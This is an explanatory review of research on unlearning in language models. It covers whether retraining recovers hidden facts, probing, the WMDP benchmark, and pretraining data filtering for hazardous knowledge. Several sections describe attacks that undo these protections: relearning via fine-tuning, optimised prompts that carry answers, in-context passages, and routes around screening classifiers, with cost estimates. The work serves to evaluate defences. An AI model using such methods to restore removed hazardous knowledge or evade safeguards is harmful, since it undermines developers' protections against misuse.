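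The way the fine-tuning data presents a fact may also affect unlearning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models unlearn a fine-tuned fact more effectively if they learned it from several paraphrases instead of a single description. This seems to conflict with what Krishnan and colleagues found, that facts with more copies and more varied wording were harder to remove, but their models learned the facts from scratch.

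The birthday result was also fragile. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about the duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. A result from one dataset that changes with a few repeated names is weak support for a general claim.

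Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a small model from scratch on a mixture of random birthdays and predictable facts, each repeated equally often, and then running the same test on both. Fine-tuning a model on both kinds of fact would also help, since the model would then learn them at the same time.

### Can retraining find a well-hidden fact?

A failed attempt to recover a fact is better evidence that the fact is gone if the test can find facts that are only hidden. Deeb and Roger therefore built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They fine-tuned only the first half of the layers on the birthdays until the model answered 98% correctly, then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. The first half still contained everything it had learned, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the second half blocking the answers.

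Deeb and Roger also made the hiding selective by using other people's random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to suppress some people's birthdays and keep others'. After unlearning, it scored 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. This shows that retraining can recover arbitrary facts even when the model has learned to hide them person by person. Deeb and Roger caution that it is unclear how far this result applies to facts hidden by less artificial methods.

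They acknowledge several other limits. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, undoing the change for $T$ would not recover $V$, and the test would miss facts that were still there. The test also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a search over training settings. Independent facts are hard to find for some subjects, and a general ability such as programming can't be split into independent parts. Removal may also be more than safety requires, since information that nobody can practically get at does no harm. They still prefer removal as a goal because developers tend to overestimate how hard their models are to break.

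The possibility of separate hiding places has become more pressing as methods have improved. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the retraining test to newer methods on Llama 3.1 8B. These are their results on Years, where the original model scored 68.4%:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on $T$ | General knowledge (65.1% originally) |
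|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

MLP Breaking trains MLP outputs to point away from their original directions. The two additions, CIR and MCU, stop this training from concentrating on the directions that the facts in the forget set share.

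The last row supports the original finding. If the model could learn the answers in $V$ from the questions in $T$, retraining should raise accuracy after every method. But retraining left accuracy near guessing after the best method, so a leak between the questions is unlikely to explain why RMU's score rose to 64%.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the direction in which a method moves the model's activations. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the activations along direction $k$, that is, how much they differ from one text to another. In a simplified model of training, retraining for $t$ steps reverses a share

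$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, t}$$

of the change in that direction, where $c$ is a constant. Suppose retraining has undone 90% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have undone only about 2%. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, which many facts share, so retraining on some facts restores the others. MCU moves the changes into low-variance directions, which tend to be specific to particular texts.

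This is close to the loophole that Deeb and Roger described. A method that changes the model separately for each fact will do well on the retraining test whether it destroys the facts or only hides them one by one. The low score is reassuring about this kind of attack, but it can't show whether the dates are gone from the weights.

### When recovery proves little

When a question has only a few possible answers, retraining can raise a model's score without recovering the removed facts. A model that has no information about a group of athletes can learn from $T$ which sport is most common, or that certain kinds of surname go with certain sports, and then do well on $V$. Guo and colleagues found an extreme case, in which retraining on half of the edited athletes was enough to re-teach the rule for the rest.

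With random birthdays, by contrast, the best guess after retraining is still right only about one time in 365. Lucky guesses are also less of a problem. If a model guesses among three equally common sports for 32 athletes, it has to get at least 16 right before the probability of doing so by chance falls below one in twenty. With 32 birthdays, the probability of getting even two right by chance is about one in 280. A few recovered birthdays are therefore strong evidence that the facts were not erased, provided that the test asks for the date itself. A four-option test loses most of this advantage because a random guess is right one time in four.

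Even when facts are independent, the format of a test can give away the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned the TOFU benchmark's facts about fictional authors into multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than the benchmark, on 100 to 500 of these questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors, even though it had seen nothing about them. The questions evidently contained clues to the right option, and in a retraining test the same rise would look like recovered knowledge.

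A prompt can also supply the answers itself. One attack optimises 100 tokens of apparent gibberish, which the attacker puts before every question. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, while answering 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions correctly takes about 1,430 bits. To test this in practice, they trained a small Llama model on the answers to a biology test and optimised a prompt on that model. They then gave the prompt to the original model, which hadn't been trained on the answers, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

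By the same arithmetic, 1,500 bits could specify the sports of about 950 athletes but the birthdays of only about 176 people. A test that adds a given amount of information can therefore mislead much more when there are few possible answers. Both counts are upper limits, since a real prompt uses its bits much less efficiently. Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much information a test could have added to the model.

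### When failure to recover proves little

A failed recovery can mean that the retraining was badly chosen. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the settings of a retraining attack and found that plain stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, recovered nothing from any model. Another optimiser damaged every model so badly that the results were meaningless. The paper argues that a setting under which no unlearned model recovers can't show which models are robust. Retraining on some of the forgotten examples recovered far more than retraining on indirect substitutes.

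The result also depends on how long the model is retrained. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The paper concludes that this retraining recovers little beyond the facts it supplies. But the score tripled, and without the same test on a model that never had the facts, we can't tell whether the model remembered the extra answers or got better at guessing.

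The form of the retraining sentences may matter more than their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to recover their full names by retraining it. They used either other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, or questions asking for the full names of different authors. The name questions worked much better. In one run with gradient ascent, they brought names back after a few updates, while the facts about the same authors recovered nothing. Full names are close to arbitrary and the scoring required an exact match, so these recoveries are convincing evidence that the names were still in the weights.

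This makes a set of birthdays better suited to a retraining test, because every question can have the same form. CounterFact's varied sentence forms may be one reason Guo and colleagues recovered so little of it. Developers can also make recovery harder by rewording the facts in many ways before unlearning them, as Yoon and colleagues did. As with MCU, it's hard to tell from a failed attack whether the rewording helps remove more of the fact or only blocks the easiest way to recover it.

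### Facts that a model has learned but can't retrieve

A model can fail to give an answer even if it has never unlearned the fact. Jang, Kim and Lee demonstrated this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026), using invented facts from five relations. They trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw a set of facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and short entries such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies learned new facts from identical statements.

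The researchers then asked for the new facts in the original form and as a list item ("- Capital of X:"), a form that neither copy had been trained on.

| Relation | Original form, statements-only copy | List form, statements-only copy | List form, five-form copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 98.3% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| Currency | 99.5% | 0.4% | 98.9% |
| Population | 99.1% | 3.8% | 99.1% |
| Founder | 99.2% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
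| Year of birth | 98.7% | 34.4% | 98.2% |

Someone who tested the statements-only copy with the list form would conclude that it had never learned most of these facts. In a separate run on capitals alone, accuracy on the list form stayed at zero even when training on the new facts lasted four times as long. Years of birth were a partial exception, which the researchers explained by saying that a year follows a colon more naturally than other answers do.

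The failure came from the model's activation just before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced it with the activation from the original form, accuracy on the list form rose from zero to 96.3%. The activation from a question about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the answer could not have come from the replacement activation. Putting the list form's activation into the original form cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

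A little practice with a form helps a model use facts it has never seen in that form. When the researchers wrote 5% of the new facts in the additional forms, accuracy on the list form rose to 38% for facts that appeared only as statements. With 20%, it rose to 74%. Retraining on $T$ might therefore work partly by teaching a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. That would still be evidence that the facts in $V$ were in the weights, since practice with the form doesn't supply the answers.

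The second result suggests a way around the problem with small answer sets. Earlier practice on currencies raised accuracy for capitals on the list form to 90%, and practice on capitals with the *wrong* answers raised it to 64%. A tester checking whether a model has lost some athletes' sports could therefore retrain it on an unrelated relation, or on questions about sport with scrambled answers. Neither would teach the model which sport is most common or which names go with it, so it would be hard to attribute correct answers to re-teaching. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested newly learned facts in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and involved no unlearning. Jang and colleagues also warn that larger models may already have more ways to retrieve a fact.

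### Looking for the fact inside the model

If the model's answers are unreliable, a tester can look for the fact in its activations, as Guo and colleagues did for athletes' sports. This quickly gets harder as the number of possible answers grows. On activations with 4,096 entries, a linear classifier for three sports has about 12,000 weights, while one for 365 birthdays has about 1.5 million. Training the birthday classifier on 1,500 people would provide only about four examples of each date.

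A classifier with that much freedom can memorise its training examples instead of reading the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, which the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes. The experimenter trains the classifier again on random labels, which it can get right only by memorising. Selectivity is the classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If selectivity is low, a good score on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Testing on people left out of the classifier's training also guards against memorising, though a person's name alone may still hint at their sport.

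Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the model a question with a proposed answer and trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether the answer was right. The classifier needs only two categories, rather than one for each possible answer. They measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the classifier scored the right answer higher.

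"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" trained a classifier to recognize right answers from a model's internal states. It tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. Measured by how often right answers ranked above wrong ones, the models held on average 40% more knowledge than their output probabilities revealed, though the gap ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. None of these models had undergone unlearning, so even an ordinary model can hold an answer that repeated sampling misses, and 1,000 wrong answers from an unlearned model are weak evidence that the fact is gone.

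The same method should work for birthdays, since a tester can propose all 365 dates and see where the right one ranks. A bad rank would still not prove that the fact is gone, because the classifier reads the activations that a question produces, and an unlearning method can disturb those while leaving the fact in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that classifiers do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the information.

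In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure how sensitive a model's error on a given text is to each weight, before and after unlearning. They compare the change for the forgotten material with the change for related material that the model should keep. On hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, three methods changed this sensitivity by less than a tenth of a percent on the forgotten material. RMU changed it by 7.1% on the forgotten material, but also by 6.0% on the related material. Methods with similar forgetting scores could change the sensitivity in quite different ways. The measure can identify methods that did almost nothing or damaged a whole subject, but Ataee and Triantafillou say that even a large change doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

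Researchers can look for a fact directly in a network's weights only when the network is very small, and they can't yet do this with large language models. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran standard unlearning methods on two-layer networks whose weights they could interpret. They could then examine whether a method had removed a concept or only kept the network from expressing it, without first having to extract the concept.

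## What does this mean for removing hazardous knowledge?

A hazardous subject, such as weapons-related biology or hacking, includes skills as well as facts, and the facts may be common or rare, arbitrary or well supported. The experiments on ordinary facts suggest that no single method will remove all of these equally well. Unlearning is also difficult because nobody can list everything it needs to remove. Keeping the subject out of the training data works better, but someone with suitable text can often undo this with little further training.

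### Four kinds of knowledge

Researchers often use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It contains at least four kinds of knowledge that a dangerous subject would also contain:

| Kind | Medical example | Possible answers | Correct answers | Predictable from something else? | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook background | Antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses | Few | Often several | Largely | High |
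| Rare specifics | The dose used in one obscure trial | Many | Usually one | Barely | Low |
| Procedures and skills | Reading a scan | No fixed list | Many ways to do it | Partly, from related skills | Varies |
| Inferable conclusions | Two drugs interact because the same enzyme breaks down both | Often few | Varies | Yes | Possibly zero |

None of the experiments described here sorted hazardous knowledge in this way, so the predictions below are inferences from work on biographies, capital cities, fictional families and similar facts.

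Textbook background will probably be the hardest to remove. Models tend to keep more of the facts they saw most often in training, and they could work out much of this background again from related facts. Developers will usually want to keep it anyway, because students and doctors need it.

Rare specifics should be the easiest hazardous knowledge to remove, provided that someone has listed them. A developer can delete the dose from an obscure trial without deleting much else. But unlearning doesn't always remove arbitrary facts, since even random birthdays were still recoverable after RMU.

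The four properties describe facts with a definite object, and the retraining test needs independent facts, so neither suits procedures and skills well. Attackers and defenders also use many of the same skills, so trying to unlearn a skill will probably either leave it in place or damage its harmless uses.

If a model can infer a conclusion from other facts, deleting the statement of that conclusion does little unless some of the supporting facts are deleted too, and those may be textbook background. The conclusion may never have appeared in the training data, in which case there is no statement to put in the forget set.

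### What the WMDP benchmark measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for this kind of unlearning, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The paper describes 4,157 questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,670.

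The questions cover material that leads up to the most dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms part of it. They leave out the most dangerous information itself because publishing it would help attackers. Li and colleagues expected that a model without the knowledge the questions cover would also lack much of what builds on it.

They tested this with CUT, a forerunner of RMU that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. In a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. General knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

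A WMDP score is a weak measure of what a model could help someone do, partly because the answer options contain clues. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Knowing 28% of the answers and guessing the rest would give the same score on average. They then removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions, about a third fewer than before.

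A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous either. Li and colleagues point out that the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps an attack requires. Recognising the right option is also easier than producing it. The test mixes kinds of knowledge, too. In the original version, about half of the cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret code or network data, which is closer to a skill than to a rare fact.

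Li and colleagues thought that a low score was more informative, because a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge. As evidence, they reported in early 2024 that classifiers could barely recover the answers from CUT's activations, and that 2,500 steps of prompt optimisation failed to extract an answer. In a later test, Deeb and Roger used retraining to restore most of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

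### Uneven removal behind a low score

A low average score can also hide the fact that a model still knows one part of a subject almost as well as before. Suppose a test covers 13 topics equally, and a model scored 62% on each before unlearning. If it now guesses on 12 topics but still scores 62% on the other, its average is below 28%.

Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in cybersecurity in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*. They wrote about 34,000 questions covering 13 stages and aims of a cyberattack, such as reconnaissance (gathering information about a target). They then treated each unlearned model as a student and used a method from education that estimates a student's mastery of each concept from their answers.

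With gradient difference, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 62.0% to 16.8%, but the model kept some proficiency in "collection", which means gathering data from a system an attacker has entered. With NPO and a retain loss, accuracy fell to 50.1%, and the model largely kept its proficiency in reconnaissance. Two other combinations of losses left the model with similar accuracies, 56.3% and 57.4%, but one mainly removed a single concept while the other weakened several.

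The damage to harmless knowledge was also uneven. Gradient difference cut accuracy on ordinary computer science from 57% to 30%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 62% to 60%.

Overall accuracy is still useful, since it correlated at 0.93 with average estimated mastery. The estimates for single concepts are less certain because they depend on the statistical model used. Average mastery after gradient difference was 21% under one such model and 12% under another. The unlearned model's accuracy of 16.8% was also below chance, which suggests that it was avoiding right answers or failing to give valid ones. Either would make its remaining knowledge harder to estimate.

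Lang and colleagues did not test why some concepts survived unlearning. Reconnaissance relies partly on ordinary ways of searching for public information, so it may be more common in training data, or overlap more with what the model was supposed to keep. Lang and colleagues did show that developers can use the finer scores to target what remains. When they generated extra text about a surviving concept and applied unlearning to that text too, the model's mastery of the concept fell, with slight further damage elsewhere. But developers can only test or generate text about a concept that someone has named.

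### What about the facts that nobody listed?

A forget set never contains every dangerous fact. Some of the missing facts are in documents the developer hasn't read, and others are too sensitive to write down. So unlearning has to generalise from the facts in the set to the rest.

If the facts are independent, the listed ones carry no information about the others. Apart from how the model happens to store them, they are linked only by their subject and by the similar text they tend to appear in. A method that generalises by subject will probably also affect harmless textbook facts about that subject.

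Li and colleagues tested CUT on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. After unlearning, the models did about as badly on these as on the published questions, so the effect had spread beyond the benchmark. It had also spread to introductory virology. The forget set consisted of papers the researchers had used to write the benchmark, and the withheld questions came from the same project, so these papers may have covered the answers to some of the withheld questions. A stricter test would use dangerous facts from papers outside the forget set.

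Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe the difficulty as an imbalance. The forget set is finite, but forgetting has to hold for every way of asking about it. The retain set is everything else the model knows, which nobody can list in full. The method therefore relies heavily on the examples of what to keep to learn where forgetting should stop.

They built a benchmark with 25 facts on each of four harmless topics, one of which is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its questions test each fact directly, in reverse and indirectly, without naming the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it under any wording. The table gives the share of Challenger facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still revealed.

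| Method and training questions | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| RMU, direct questions only | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| RMU, fuller training set | 8% | 68% | 96% |
| Gradient difference, direct questions only | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Gradient difference, fuller training set | 4% | 4% | 0% |

The fuller set added reversed questions to the forget set and expanded the retain set with facts about the shuttle's earlier flights, questions with similar wording, and unrelated uses of the word "Challenger". With this set, gradient difference also preserved more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 45% on the retain questions instead of 24% (the original model scored 51%).

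RMU apparently responded to the word "Challenger" rather than to the topic. It disrupted answers to any question containing the capitalized word, including one about its letters, but had no effect when the word was lowercase. That would explain why the model could still answer indirect questions. Hazardous papers share a lot of technical vocabulary, so a method could remove a whole subject by responding to those terms and still miss a question asked in plain language.

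Peleg and colleagues tested new wordings of the 25 listed facts, but did not test any unlisted facts. Their results show that better training data helps a method cover the facts in that data, which is easier than covering facts left out of it.

Reaching unlisted facts may also conflict with removing them permanently. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining quickly reverses changes to the directions that many facts share, while changes specific to particular texts last longer. But a method can only affect an unlisted fact by changing something that fact shares with the listed ones. If this holds generally, the changes that generalise best will also be the easiest to undo. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

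### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Filtering avoids some of these problems because it removes text before the model learns from it. The developer doesn't have to find a fact in the weights, or even know that a document contains it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology with potentially dangerous uses. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. A weaker version used a classifier late in training to restore some of the harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

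The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they weren't shown the answer options. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected after training did.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles showed most clearly the difference between hiding knowledge and removing it. It quickly restored biology knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts activations much as RMU does, but had no effect on the filtered models. The articles are very unlikely to contain specialist answers, so the restored knowledge must have still been in the weights.

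Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth.

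Filtering needs a good classifier, though. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in label errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more text made up for a poor classifier, but the model also lost some other knowledge. They also warn that larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined filtering with unlearning in *DETER*. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they applied one step of gradient ascent to some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text a model with about 1 billion parameters had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

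| Protection | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

Glarou and Jaggi's gradient ascent also made the model worse at medical text and exam questions outside the documents they used, which is encouraging if the list of documents is incomplete. But they did not test a list that misses a whole branch of the subject. The amounts of text are also small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is only 0.01% of the model's training data.

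These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the models were smaller and were trained on much less text. The tests also measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it can learn an arbitrary fact only from a document that contains it. Prediction loss may therefore recover long before the model learns rare facts.

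Filtering can be as uneven as unlearning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of text. In their largest model, one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the total performance lost in predicting viral sequences. Restoring that performance took at most about $80 of computing time.

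Filtering should work best on rare, specific facts, because they appear in few documents. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) similarly argues that keyword filters can remove specific facts and historical events more easily than abstract ideas, and warns that governments could use the same tools to suppress information. It is less clear that filtering works for skills. Lang and colleagues argue that retraining on cleaned data can't remove a harmful ability, since it often comes from many scattered sources. The results in *Deep Ignorance* are evidence against this for factual questions, but its tests did not cover carrying out procedures.

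There is little public evidence on how well filtering works in the leading commercial models. By August 2025 several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### Is it enough to make the knowledge hard to reach?

There is a good case that hiding hazardous knowledge is enough when a model stays on a developer's own servers. Users have no access to the weights, and the developer can screen both their questions and the model's answers. Hidden knowledge also remains available to people who need it. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the original. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gets a similar result with one model by training it to answer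 hazardous questions only after a special marker that the developer's server adds. If a user types the marker into a question, the model refuses. The paper acknowledges that keeping the knowledge is a risk if someone gets around this control.

Hiding may also do less damage. Removing an inferable conclusion can mean removing ordinary science, whereas a refusal can cover the conclusion alone.

The case against hiding hazardous knowledge is strongest when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model and the developer can't recall the copies. As the Wikipedia experiment shows, an attacker may not need any dangerous text, and a user could undo the protection by accident. Even if the model stays on the developer's servers, hiding depends on every other safeguard holding, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways to get past the classifiers that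 screen questions and answers.

Filtering is not a complete defense, because an attacker can put the knowledge back. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the text may be the main obstacle, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce. An attacker can also skip fine-tuning and put the information in the prompt. When the researchers did this with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones.

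Removing knowledge from a model, rather than only hiding it, is most useful for arbitrary facts. An attacker can recover a hidden fact from the model without ever having known it. To restore a rare fact to a filtered model, the attacker has to supply it, and someone who already has the fact gains little by teaching it to a model. Removal gives less protection for skills and conclusions, because even if the attacker has to find text to train on, the model might learn general patterns from that text and then go beyond it.

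Developers can combine filtering with circuit breaking. Models with both were the most resistant across the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and circuit breaking stopped the models from using passages in the prompt. No combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also put such a passage in the prompt.
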